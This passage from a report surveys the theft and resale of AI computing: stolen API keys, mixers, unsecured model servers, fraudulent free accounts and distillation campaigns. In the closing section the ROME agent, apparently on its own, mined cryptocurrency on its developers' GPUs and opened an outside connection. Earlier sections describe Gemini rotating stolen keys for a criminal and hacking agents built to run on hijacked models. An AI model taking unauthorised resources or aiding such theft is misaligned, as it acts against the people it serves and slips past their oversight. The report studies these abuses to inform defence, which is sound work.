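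Leon showed that thieves could use these keys, but not that any had done so. Bills soon emerged, some more clearly linked to the flaw than others. The $82,314 charge to a three-developer software firm in Mexico dates from 11 and 12 February, shortly before Leon published his finding. The Hacker News (2026) reported the charge alongside that finding and said nobody knew whether anyone had exploited the flaw. Truffle Security later listed the bill among the flaw's consequences. According to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, the developers said Google had not offered to reduce the charge.

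The link is clearer in the case of a family tyre shop in Brazil, which a relative of the owners described on Google's developer forum in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*. The shop's Maps key had begun to work for Gemini, and someone ran up about $14,000 on it nine days before Google's fix took effect. The billing data took ten hours to appear. Another customer, in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, blamed a Maps key from 2018.

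Quick action and access restrictions don't always prevent large losses. TechRadar reports that a solo developer revoked a key within minutes of a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400 because Google's billing figures lagged behind actual use. A Japanese company lost about $128,000 even though it had restricted which network addresses could connect. *$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key* describes a smaller loss, which happened in a single burst through a key left in an app's public code.

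### Estimates and actual bills

| Amount | Period | Where the figure comes from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $46,080 | One day | Estimate: full starting quota for Claude 2 in four regions | Brucato |
| Over $100,000 | One day | Estimate: scaled up for a more expensive model | Sysdig |
| Over $100,000 | One day | Observed by Mandiant in some break-ins | Muncaster |
| Up to $1 million | Until the thieves lost access | Observed by Mandiant at some organisations | Muncaster |
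| About $600,000 | Three weeks | Victim's own account, at the price of the free credits | METR |
| $82,314 | Two days | Victim's post on Reddit | The Hacker News |
| About $14,000 | Less than a day, apparently | Victim's post on Google's forum | *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* |

The estimates have held up fairly well. METR's loss of about $29,000 a day and the Mexican firm's $41,000 a day are both below Sysdig's first upper estimate, while the losses on Mandiant's worst days are above it. This is partly luck, since models, prices and quotas changed between 2024 and 2026.

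Most of these figures come from security vendors, which sell protection against what they measure and so have good reason to publish their most alarming cases. Sysdig sells cloud monitoring, Truffle Security sells help with leaked keys, and Google owns Mandiant, which charges companies to investigate break-ins. Google also sells cloud computing and AI models, so it has some reason not to exaggerate the risk of buying them. Victims who post on forums usually want a refund, but they quote invoices that Google can check.

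METR's account is valuable because METR had nothing to sell and had to admit an embarrassing lapse. It supports the vendors' main claim that one stolen key can yield hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of inference. It doesn't show how often this happens. People who lose $40 rarely post about it on a forum, and victims who never look closely at their bills don't appear in anyone's figures.

### Will thieves stop mining?

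Google expects criminals to prioritise LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on, and Sysdig already calls it "the new cryptomining". LLMjacking is more profitable because a thief who can sell stolen inference for even a twentieth of the provider's price earns more than one who mines cryptocurrency.

Mining is still less trouble than reselling stolen access, because a reseller has to find buyers and answer their complaints when a key stops working. Thieves can sometimes do both. At one LiteLLM gateway that Microsoft investigated, the intruders targeted the stored credentials and also made money from the server's processing power.

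## Resale of stolen AI access, and use of unsecured servers

The people who buy stolen access matter more to the budget claim than the thieves do. Few people can break into a cloud account, so if thieves didn't resell access, almost every principal would still have to pay the provider's price. A buyer needs only a modest fee and a way to find a seller. Crystal Morin of Sysdig wrote in February 2026 that compromising AI infrastructure no longer takes technical skill, because people can buy the access.

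Some buyers still struggle to use AI tools. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes newcomers to criminal forums who offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and forum members who asked one another for help with basic setup. Someone who can't set up a chatbot would probably get little use from a hundred agents. But running an agent is legal and well documented, and far more people know how to do it than know how to break into a company.

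### How a mixer works

An LLM mixer is a gateway with a pool of stolen keys. When a customer's agent sends a request, the gateway attaches one of the keys, passes the request to the provider and returns the answer. Customers don't need to see the key, so they can't easily copy it and stop paying the reseller.

Pooling also makes the service more reliable, because it can keep running when victims discover thefts and revoke keys. Suppose a stolen key has a one in five chance of failing each day. Someone with a single key would probably lose access within a week. If a mixer has ten keys that fail independently, the chance of losing all ten on the same day is about one in 10 million. In practice, the failures are not independent, since a mixer may get many keys from one victim, who can revoke them all at once.

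The trade involves at least three jobs: finding access, testing it and selling it. Selling has little to do with breaking into companies, which may be why the groups Google observed had specialised. An intruder who supplies a mixer doesn't have to find customers.

Palo Alto Networks calls the grey-market vendors "transfer stations". SOCRadar, another security company, calls what they sell "dark tokens", whether it comes from stolen or fake accounts. SOCRadar places the centre of the market in China but finds demand worldwide. It expects the trade to grow as the gap between official and underground prices widens.

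### Jet Night

The mixer Jet Night offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250, according to Markovic, and Google concluded from the difference that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. Google had also identified someone who was supplying the service with stolen keys. The price alone wouldn't prove that Jet Night relied on them, since a reseller could also use free credits.

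The press accounts differ on whether the 500,000 calls in under eight hours are connected to the bill of almost $1 million. Markovic attributes both to this supplier. Sugue links the bill to "one incident" involving a $60 service, and the calls to "one case" that she doesn't connect to it. The accounts are compatible and Markovic's is more specific, so the calls and the bill probably concern the same victim.

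The whole bill is less likely to have built up in those eight hours. In the passage Muncaster quotes, Google reported single-day charges of more than $100,000 and used $1 million only for cumulative totals. If its investigators had seen nearly $1 million in one working day, they would probably have given that as the daily figure. If the bill built up over days or weeks, the average call cost less than the $2 the figures would otherwise imply.

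Jet Night would have had to sell about 16,700 months of subscriptions to take in $1 million. But the resellers didn't have to cover the bill, only their own costs and whatever they paid the supplier. At Sysdig's ratio, someone who used $1 million of stolen machine time to mine cryptocurrency would earn about $19,000, which Jet Night could take in from 315 subscribers in a month.

A flat fee also changes how a budget limits an agent. An ordinary reseller charges a lower price *q* for each unit of computing, so a buyer with twice the money gets twice the computing. Under an unlimited plan, everyone who can pay $60 gets the same access, and additional tokens are free. The agent in the earlier example used $50 worth of inference on one task, so two such tasks would be worth more than the monthly fee. A subscriber who ran ten a day would get about $15,000 worth of inference in a month, if the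 service could handle the load.

Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel. Markovic thinks they probably happened because victims had found the break-ins and revoked the keys. This suggests that the service depended on a few large sources of access at a time. Markovic also describes a second resale operation, which got its AI access through a web domain that imitated one of the victim's internal machines. The operation's paying customers used up the victim's quotas.

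### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

The marketplace behind Operation Bizarre Bazaar got the AI access it sold from servers their owners had left unsecured. Pillar set up decoy servers that recorded what anyone tried to do with them, and traced the activity to a seller.

Bots first searched the internet for AI systems that accepted requests from anyone. Machines linked to the marketplace tested these systems two to eight hours later, on average, listing the available models and checking the quality of their answers. The marketplace offered access to more than 30 AI providers. It advertised on Telegram and Discord and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal, so customers didn't need to know much about the criminal underground.

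Pillar describes the scanner, the tester and the marketplace as three connected actors, but the evidence that different people do these jobs is weaker than the evidence that the jobs are distinct. Pillar says the marketplace may run its own scanners, and it traced the operation to one person who uses the name "Hecker", which appeared in the greeting on the marketplace's administration page.

Pillar counted 35,000 sessions, an average of 972 a day, which implies a period of 36 days, though press accounts give 40. The total is a poor guide to the size of the marketplace. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign whose operators seemed to want access to companies' internal systems rather than free inference. Each session was also only an attempt on a decoy, so the total reflects how actively people were looking for open systems, not how much computing they found or sold.

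### Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group of resellers, which it calls Storm-2139, in a federal court in Virginia. In February 2025 it named four of the defendants, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company alleged that the group's members had collected customers' exposed credentials, used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own, and altered what the services would do. It said they then resold the access with instructions for making prohibited images, such as sexual images of celebrities.

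Microsoft divided the network into creators, who built the tools, providers, who adapted and supplied them, and users, who made the images. Google found a similar division almost two years later, but the users in Microsoft's case wanted images that Microsoft would not have sold them at any price, rather than cheap inference. The case is good evidence that people can organise the resale of stolen AI access across several countries, but it does little to show that the buyers were short of money.

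### What buyers pay

Other sellers have advertised larger discounts than Jet Night. The security company ReliaQuest found a forum seller who claimed to resell official API keys for several models. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Bitsight studied 16 underground forums and found a reseller offering GLM, an openly published model. The table shows how much AI use a buyer's budget would cover under each offer if the seller delivered what the advertisement promised.

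| Offer | Advertised price | How many times further a budget goes |
|---|---|---|
| Jet Night's unlimited plan | About $60 a month, against $100 to $250 | 1.7 to 4.2, compared with a legitimate subscription |
| Marketplace in Operation Bizarre Bazaar | 40% to 60% off | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| Forum seller of API keys | 80% off | 5 |
| Reseller of GLM | $0.053 per million tokens read, against $1.12 | 21 |

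The GLM offer looks by far the best compared with the official price, but anyone may run GLM on their own or rented machines. The reseller could be using hijacked servers, running the model cheaply and legally, or selling something worse under the same name. A buyer of stolen access has nobody to complain to, and may not notice the difference until an agent fails at a task the real model could do.

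Buyers also risk having their own details exposed. According to Pogorelec, a 2026 breach at WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription tiers of about 19,000 users. A hobbyist might reasonably decide that a 40% discount isn't worth this risk, but someone already committing crimes has less to lose.

### Servers without a lock

A principal can avoid both the thief and the reseller by finding an unsecured model server. Many people run AI models on their own machines with Ollama, a free program that requires no password unless the owner adds one. The missing password is harmless while only the owner's computer can reach the server, but if the owner connects it to the internet without protection, anyone who finds it can use the model. Clark (2026) points out in *LLMjacking evolved* that such a server has no quota and does not bill for use.

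Estimates of the number of unsecured servers range from about 20,000 to 175,000, largely because people have counted different things. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports nearly 20,000, based on Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. It also cites a study that found a total of 152,137 over 362 days. Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 in more than 130 countries. A total collected over a year includes servers that were open for only a day, and may count a machine twice if its network address changes. The number open at any one time is therefore probably closer to 20,000, and some of those are decoys.

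The models an unsecured server can run depend on its hardware. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, can be compressed to about half a byte each. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. One with 70 billion needs about 35 gigabytes, more than most single graphics cards hold. The largest open models have many times more parameters and need several expensive cards. An unsecured server is therefore much more likely to offer a small model than one that could compete with the best commercial models.

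Small models are already cheap, so using one for free saves little money. Suppose an open server can process 1,000 tokens a second, including both input and output. That is about 86 million tokens a day. If a legitimate provider charged ten cents per million tokens for a similar model, the user would save less than $9 a day. By comparison, the thief in the METR case used about $29,000 worth of access a day with one stolen key.

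Some open servers do run up a bill, because Ollama and gateways such as LiteLLM can pass requests on to larger models in the cloud. Someone who finds such a server can use a much better model than the owner's hardware could run. If the cloud model is a paid one, usage is metered and limited by a quota, much as it is with a stolen key.

### What the OllamaDrama decoys recorded

Elzer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, studied what strangers do when they find an open Ollama server. They set up four decoys, two with a commercial cloud provider in Frankfurt and two on a university network, and ran them for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. The decoys advertised models of up to 70 billion parameters but had no model behind them. Two gave fixed replies, while the other two could also do simple sums, repeat a word on request and keep track of a visitor's earlier requests.

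The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses. In 79% of them, visitors only asked which models or which version of the software the server had. In another 56,063, or 19%, visitors asked a model to do something. More than half of these requests were arithmetic questions such as seven times eight, presumably as a quick check that the server had a working model.

Requests for useful work were rare. The researchers classed 51 requests as coding, about one in every 1,100 sent to a model. A few visitors offered the model tools to read a file, write a file or check the weather, which suggests they were trying to run it as an agent. Others wanted the server mainly for its processing power and tried to install cryptocurrency miners.

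These results probably understate how much people use real open servers, because a visitor who wanted code from a 70-billion-parameter model and got a stock phrase would soon leave. The decoys could measure interest in open servers quite well, but could not show what someone would do with one that worked. Not all the visitors are thieves, since researchers and search engines also scan the internet for open servers.

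The researchers found 172 requests with instructions for the model to pretend to be a different and more capable one, either a coding version of the Chinese model Kimi or a recent version of GLM. They don't explain the instructions, but a reseller might add them so that if a customer asked the model its name, it would give the name of the model the customer had paid for.

About 17% of the requests sent to a model specified one that runs in the cloud. If the decoys had been real servers with access to those models, their owners could have had to pay for the usage. Visitors also tried 3,832 times to download models onto the decoys, from only 45 addresses. Some chose versions altered so that they no longer refuse requests, which suggests that these visitors wanted to choose what ran on someone else's hardware.

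### From role-play to agents

In 2024 most of the known use of stolen access did not involve agents. Sysdig classed about 95% of the prompts in its sample from that year as role-play, in which a user converses with a fictional character. The sample may be unrepresentative, because thieves who avoided accounts that recorded prompts may have had other customers. Still, it is consistent with resale opening expensive models to people with little skill or money, who used them for entertainment.

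The share of prompts is also a poor measure of the share of computing. An agent that rereads a long record at every step can use more tokens in one task than a person uses in months of conversation. If one customer in 20 ran agents, that customer could account for most of the bill.

By 2026 sellers were advertising to people who run AI agents. The forum seller whom ReliaQuest found explicitly welcomed customers who used "self-replicating AI agents" for malicious purposes. Pogorelec describes a hacking agent whose buyer enters stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, chooses targets and caps how much of the key owner's money the agent can spend. The seller claimed the agent had made 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but the figures came from the seller's own dashboard and Bitsight could not verify them. An advertisement is reasonable evidence that a seller expects demand, but it doesn't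 establish that anyone has bought the product or that it works.

Decoy servers provide more direct evidence. *Bring Your Own Agent*, from the security company Zenity, describes three people who connected agents to Zenity's decoys on 19 and 20 March 2026. One aimed Strix, an agent that looks for security flaws, at a French auction site, but Zenity blocked the attempt. Another supplied 150 hacking tools but no target, and the third sent little more than greetings through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

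The Strix case gives an idea of how much an agent's user might save. The instructions ran to 140,000 characters, or about 35,000 tokens, and told the agent to take at least 2,000 steps. Zenity notes that these programs resend their full instructions with every request. Over 2,000 steps, the instructions alone would come to 70 million tokens. At the invented price of $10 per million, they would cost $700 before any discount for repeated text, which a student might well be unable to afford. At ten cents per million, a more likely price for the models on an open server, they would cost $7.

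In June, Clark observed someone using an open Ollama server to develop a hacking agent. The person ran and revised the agent for about 15 hours in four sessions, and all of its targets were practice systems on private networks. Clark acknowledges that the agent could have had a legitimate purpose, but using the server was still theft. The agent had settings for commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its developer had apparently redirected it to the free server.

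Clark concludes that the cost of running offensive AI tools is "collapsing toward zero" for anyone willing to steal computing. But this developer's costs may have been low already. Clark estimates that the agent makes hundreds of model calls per attack. If an attack took 500 calls of 10,000 tokens each, it would use 5 million tokens, which would cost 50 cents at ten cents per million. The developer may have cared more about anonymity or avoiding a ban than about the money.

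Symantec's decoys recorded the most ambitious agent. Its operators designed it to run on hijacked models and take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, according to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026). It had about 74 tools for tasks such as finding targets and stealing credentials, and it could also install cryptocurrency miners. If each action used 10,000 tokens, a full run would use a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at the invented price of $10 per million. Few individuals would pay that for one run. The agent did not actually take 100,000 actions, because the decoy recorded its instructions without carrying them out.

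These cases show that some people try to run agents on computing they haven't paid for, but not how common this is. Security companies set up the decoys, look for attacks in the recorded activity and publish the alarming ones. An agent that used a stolen key to write ordinary business software would attract much less attention, and its requests might look just like the victim's own.

Two reports describe campaigns against real victims. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a hacktivist, someone who breaks into computers for a political cause, who used stolen API keys and sustained a campaign against several victims. Anthropic writes that such a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker who ran a political Telegram channel for Americans, with about 17,000 subscribers. From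 September 2025, he used Google's Gemini to write posts, set up servers and help with fraud. Gemini also rotated his stolen API keys. These keys were probably for AI services, in which case Gemini was helping to maintain the operation's supply of computing power.

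## False accounts: free trials, credits and unpaid bills

People use false accounts to take computing from the provider itself, through free trials, credits and unpaid bills. Providers can afford to give almost anyone a free trial because each is worth little, but a thousand claimed by one person can be worth a lot. Morin (2022), writing for Sysdig, calls this abuse of free accounts "freejacking".

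### How small allowances add up

Suppose someone opens *N* accounts, each with a free allowance worth *a* dollars. The provider recognises a share *k* of them as false and closes them before they have done any work. The rest yield computing worth

*X* = *N* × *a* × (1 − *k*).

If each account costs *c* to open, including the value of the time spent, all *N* accounts cost *N* × *c*. The scheme is profitable whenever *a* × (1 − *k*) is greater than *c*.

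That condition doesn't depend on the number of accounts. If one false account is worth opening, so are ten thousand, unless opening more makes them easier to spot. It probably does, because accounts opened by the same program tend to look alike.

In an example with invented figures, someone opens 1,000 accounts at 50 cents each. Each account has a $10 allowance, and the provider closes 40% of the accounts early. The table shows the result and how it changes when the provider alters one term at a time.

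| What the provider does | Computing obtained | Cost of the accounts | Computing per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6,000 | $500 | $12 |
| Halves the allowance to $5 | $3,000 | $500 | $6 |
| Closes 80% of the accounts early | $2,000 | $500 | $4 |
| Adds a check that raises the cost of an account to $7 | $6,000 | $7,000 | $0.86 |

With these figures, only the extra check makes the scheme lose money, and a check that raised the cost to $5 would still leave a small profit. Even so, a provider has a good reason to prefer checks to smaller allowances, because an honest customer goes through a check once, while someone with a thousand accounts has to get through it a thousand times. A smaller allowance takes as much from the honest customer as from each false account.

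Free computing also comes in small amounts, which hardly matters to a cryptocurrency miner but is awkward for an agent on a long task. The 100-step task described earlier would cost about $50 at the invented price of $10 per million tokens. A $10 allowance would cover about the first 44 steps, but the fourth such allowance would cover only about 12, because the agent has a longer record to reread at each step. A program could move the task from one account to the next, but the work might stop at each move.

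### A thousand free computers

In 2014 two researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox, Rob Ragan and Oscar Salazar, built a network of free accounts on services for developing and testing software, to show that it was possible. Their program signed up for the accounts and controlled them together, much as criminals control a botnet, a network of computers infected with malware. The summary of their talk, Black Hat's *CloudBots* (2014), says the project cost $0 and in effect calls it semi-legal, because it broke the services' terms.

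The network had around a thousand computers, according to Packet Storm's *How Hackers Hid A Money Mining Botnet In Amazons Cloud*, though Ragan mentions thousands of accounts in Dark Reading's *CloudBot*. It could have earned as much as $1,750 a week by mining the cryptocurrency Litecoin, according to Softpedia's *Cloud Botnets Used for Mining Crypto Currency*. That is $1.75 a week from each of a thousand machines, too little for any provider to notice on a single account. At that rate, the network would have earned about $91,000 in a year if the accounts had lasted and the price of Litecoin had held.

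Most services had done little to prevent this. Cloudmark's *Why I Hate Free Stuff* (2014) reports that 66% of them used only a very simple test to tell people from programs. Ragan and Salazar argued that an email address is poor evidence that a new person has signed up, and recommended further checks, such as a text message to a phone. Their slides, Bishop Fox's *CloudBots* (2014), present this as a choice between usability and security. That is fair, because some honest customers give up when a form requires more information.

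Other people were already exploiting free offers for profit. Ragan and Salazar said this had led companies such as AppFog and Engine Yard to restrict or withdraw their offers during the research.

### PurpleUrchin

Eight years later Sysdig found a criminal operation of the same kind, which it named PurpleUrchin. It mined cryptocurrency on free accounts at GitHub, Heroku, Buddy and other services that automatically test and run programmers' code. Such services have to run whatever code their customers submit, which can include a miner.

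Sysdig counted more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy, according to TechTarget. Sysdig also estimated that each account cost its provider $15 a month at GitHub and $7 to $10 at the others, according to Vumetric's *Purpleurchin cryptocurrency miners spotted scouring free GitHub, Heroku accounts* (2022). If all the accounts ran for a full month, the providers together would have lost about $21,000 to $29,000. The operators earned much less, because the obscure coins they mined, such as Tidecoin and Yenten, brought in little profit.

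Sysdig published its findings in October 2022, but the operation continued and peaked in November, when it created three to five GitHub accounts every minute. That rate comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which collected more than 250 gigabytes of the operation's data. If the operators kept up that rate all day, they opened about 4,300 to 7,200 accounts.

Unit 42 counted more than 130,000 accounts, about 44 times as many as Sysdig, probably because they counted different things. Sysdig seems to have seen the accounts in use over a short period, while Unit 42 counted accounts created over the life of the operation, many of which may have lasted only days or hours. At $7 to $15 each, 130,000 accounts would have cost the providers $0.9 million to $2 million if every one had run for a month. The real loss was presumably lower, by an amount that depends on how quickly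 the providers closed the accounts.

Some of the accounts also had unpaid balances because their operators had gone beyond the free allowance and used paid services on credit. These services can be worth far more per account than the free allowance.

### Ho Jun Jia and a borrowed reputation

In 2017 Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, forged US driving licences for members of a dark-web forum and received the personal details of 70 people in return. One of them was Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. Ho took over Merrill's American Express account and opened an AWS account in Merrill's name, according to The Star's report of the court case (2022). Between November 2017 and January 2018 he bought about $5.2 million worth of cloud computing from AWS. He got about $250,000 worth from Google in the same way.

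Ho used the computing to mine cryptocurrency, and persuaded AWS to keep supplying him even after he left a $1.8 million bill unpaid. US prosecutors alleged that he was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, 2019). AWS suspended the account in January 2018, after repeatedly emailing "Merrill" about payment without success (Singapore Police Force, *Mined Over Matter*, 2024).

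Merrill's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud, but the payments were later refunded, so the cloud companies bore the loss. The fraud started with a stolen identity and a stolen card, but most of the computing was provided on credit that was never repaid.

Ho also tried the scheme with the details of a man named Harold Borland and got $21 worth of computing. The difference may be partly luck, but a provider has good reason to be patient with a customer who appears to be rich. Ho's own budget had little to do with how much he could use, because AWS thought it was extending credit to the founder of a famous company.

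A Singapore court sentenced Ho to ten years in prison in June 2022. The sentence covered other offences too, including drug use.

### Charles Parks and the training company

Between January and August 2021, Charles Parks of Omaha, Nebraska, registered numerous accounts with two well-known cloud providers, using various names and companies of his own, including MultiMillionaire LLC. He told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once, but no such company existed. He obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing on credit and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York.

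Prosecutors alleged that Parks also talked the providers into giving him higher levels of service and letting him pay later (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*, 2024). According to Reddick, in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, he had five accounts at one of the companies and twice began using a new one within a day of the company suspending the last for non-payment and fraud.

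Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. He had boasted in a video that he spent ten days writing a "really nice crypto script" and didn't work for the rest of the year.

Parks mined about 28 cents of cryptocurrency for each dollar of computing. At Sysdig's ratio for Monero, $3.5 million of computing would have yielded about $66,000. He probably did better because he also mined Ether, which suited graphics chips and rose steeply in price in 2021.

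These losses happened even though the providers were watching. AWS chased Ho for payment, and Parks's providers asked him about his unusual data use and unpaid balances, but both men gave answers that the companies accepted for a while. In the formula, credit makes *a* so large that *N* can be one or five instead of thousands, so the fraud depends on keeping a few accounts open.

Neither man appears to have had nearly enough money to pay for what he used, so both cases are strong evidence against the budget claim's second premise. At the invented token price, $3.5 million would buy about 70,000 of the 100-step tasks. But no agents of that kind existed in 2021, and a customer who deferred payment today would still need the provider to allow that much use of its AI models.

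### False accounts at Anthropic

For some years, free access to AI platforms was mainly useful for mining cryptocurrency too. Clark (2023), in *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked*, describes people who took free online courses that came with access to Google's AI platform and used that access for mining. By 2026, the models themselves were valuable enough that companies used false accounts to reach them.

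In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Many developers legitimately do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, with over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The companies mostly targeted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using tools, which are the abilities an agent needs.

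The accounts came largely from resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

The 24,000 accounts averaged a modest 670 or so exchanges each, but they were not all free trials. Anthropic calls them fraudulent because of who was behind them, and it noticed that some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, so someone was paying for at least part of the use. Anthropic's later report, *Countering misuse of AI* (2026), mentions virtual payment cards as well as fake and stolen ones. It is unclear how much of the computing Anthropic gave away, how much the owners of stolen cards paid for and how much the companies bought at full price.

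None of the three companies had replied publicly by the time TechInformed covered the accusation. That summer, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to a related American accusation about Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. The ministry said that the accusation lacked evidence, that companies in both countries use distillation, and that American firms had distilled Chinese models. The research centre CSET translated the statement under the title *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

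Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and hasn't released the account records that would let outsiders check the attribution. But it has described its evidence in some detail, saying it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched the timing of MiniMax's traffic to the company's public product plans. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that American agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September.

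In a June letter, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, it put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges. The periods overlap, so either the traffic grew sharply after the letter or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba shifted to another.

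### Companies that could have paid

Alibaba is one of China's largest companies and could easily afford Claude. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges would cost about $15 million at the invented price. But Alibaba couldn't open an ordinary account, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic also objects to competitors training on Claude's answers without permission, so even an American company would probably have needed to hide that aim.

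If true, the accusations are good evidence that a determined company can keep thousands of false accounts running at an AI provider, but weak evidence of what principals with little money can do. Organising 25,000 accounts requires hiring staff or paying a reseller, and Alibaba could afford both.

The resellers' other customers may include poorer people. Once a rich company's orders have made a network worth building, resellers can also serve hobbyists at little extra cost, and the hobbyists' requests help hide the company's. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used resold access and many throwaway accounts to run more than 4,700 AI characters on dating apps, according to Anthropic. The characters sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks to people who thought they were talking to humans. Such a business has to care about the cost of each message, but it too was in a country where Anthropic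 does not sell.

Another case in Anthropic's report comes closer to a principal with no budget. Someone in Iran used free Claude accounts, spread over 16 single-user organisations, to develop malware and fake login pages aimed at other Iranians. Free accounts were enough because the person used Claude to write and test the tools in small pieces, not to run the attacks. This doesn't show that the person lacked money, since Anthropic doesn't allow accounts in Iran either.

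Sixteen free accounts are also far fewer than 24,000. A free account's allowance is enough for a person asking questions, but an agent working through the night would soon use it up. To run agents at scale, a principal would need a great many free accounts, each of which the provider could detect.

### What providers changed, and who paid for it

The simplest response is to stop giving computing away. Heroku announced in August 2022 that it would end its free plans, citing fraud and abuse, and did so that November. This ended freejacking at Heroku, but students and hobbyists with small websites there had to start paying or move.

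Providers that keep a free offer usually make accounts harder to open. Clark notes that by 2023 many services required a payment card and had other limits that made trial accounts look like an inefficient source of computing, but he found people abusing them anyway. A card check takes most honest customers a minute, but it can shut out teenagers and adults in countries where few people have cards that work abroad. These groups are among the people to whom free computing matters most.

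Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its special programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened verification for all three. Such programmes tend to serve people who can't easily pay the full price. Honest students now have more to prove, which may be harder for those at small or unfamiliar colleges than for those at famous universities.

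Providers can also check customers after they open an account. Anthropic may ask a customer to prove their identity if it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. Most customers therefore don't have to prove their identity, though an innocent customer who travels or shares an office connection could presumably look suspicious.

Some changes affect people who pay in full. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, to make copied answers less useful for training. This leaves developers with less information when they study why an agent made a mistake. With the model Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions and messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation, which may make it harder for developers to trim an agent's record to save tokens.

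Free offers will probably continue despite the abuse, because they bring in customers and sometimes useful data. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, gave developers a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model in 2026 and then extended it. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi wanted the developers' requests, which it saved and sent to Claude through more than 1,500 accounts to train its own models on the answers.

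## Agents that take resources without being told to

In every case so far, a person or a company chose to use computing they hadn't paid for. Even when Gemini rotated a Russian speaker's stolen API keys, it did so for someone who wanted to use them. But an agent can also take resources that its principal never asked it to take, and that principal may be honest. Someone who gives an agent $100 might reasonably expect it to use no more than $100 worth of computing. If the agent finds another *X* units for itself, it can do up to *f*(*B*/*p* + *X*), as a thief's agent can, but its principal doesn't know about *X* and can't plan for it.

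An agent's allowance is usually much smaller than its principal's budget. A company with billions of dollars might give an agent one machine, no money and no internet connection. The agent can exceed that allowance without using more than the company could pay for. In three cases that came to light between December 2025 and October 2026, agents used resources in ways that nobody had authorised. The cases differ in which of these two limits, if either, the agent exceeded.

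### ROME and its developers' processors

ROME is an agent for programming and similar work, built by a team affiliated with Alibaba. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, reports that during this training Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

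The developers first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured system, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. They compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. They also saw in the logs that ROME had started the actions itself. It had used graphics chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and had once opened a remote-access connection to a machine outside the company. Its task instructions included none of this, and the tasks did not require it.

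ROME took processing time from its own developers, but why it did so is unclear. The developers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training. "Instrumental" would normally mean that the behaviour helped ROME towards some other goal, but mining cryptocurrency did not help with the programming tasks. In describing the incident, the developers don't report how much was mined or who would have received the coins.

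This was borrowed computing, like the mining at Sarov. ROME used only machines its developers were already providing, but it acted against their interests by leaving less computing for the work they wanted done. Mining could in theory have earned ROME money to spend elsewhere, but only about two cents per dollar of machine time.

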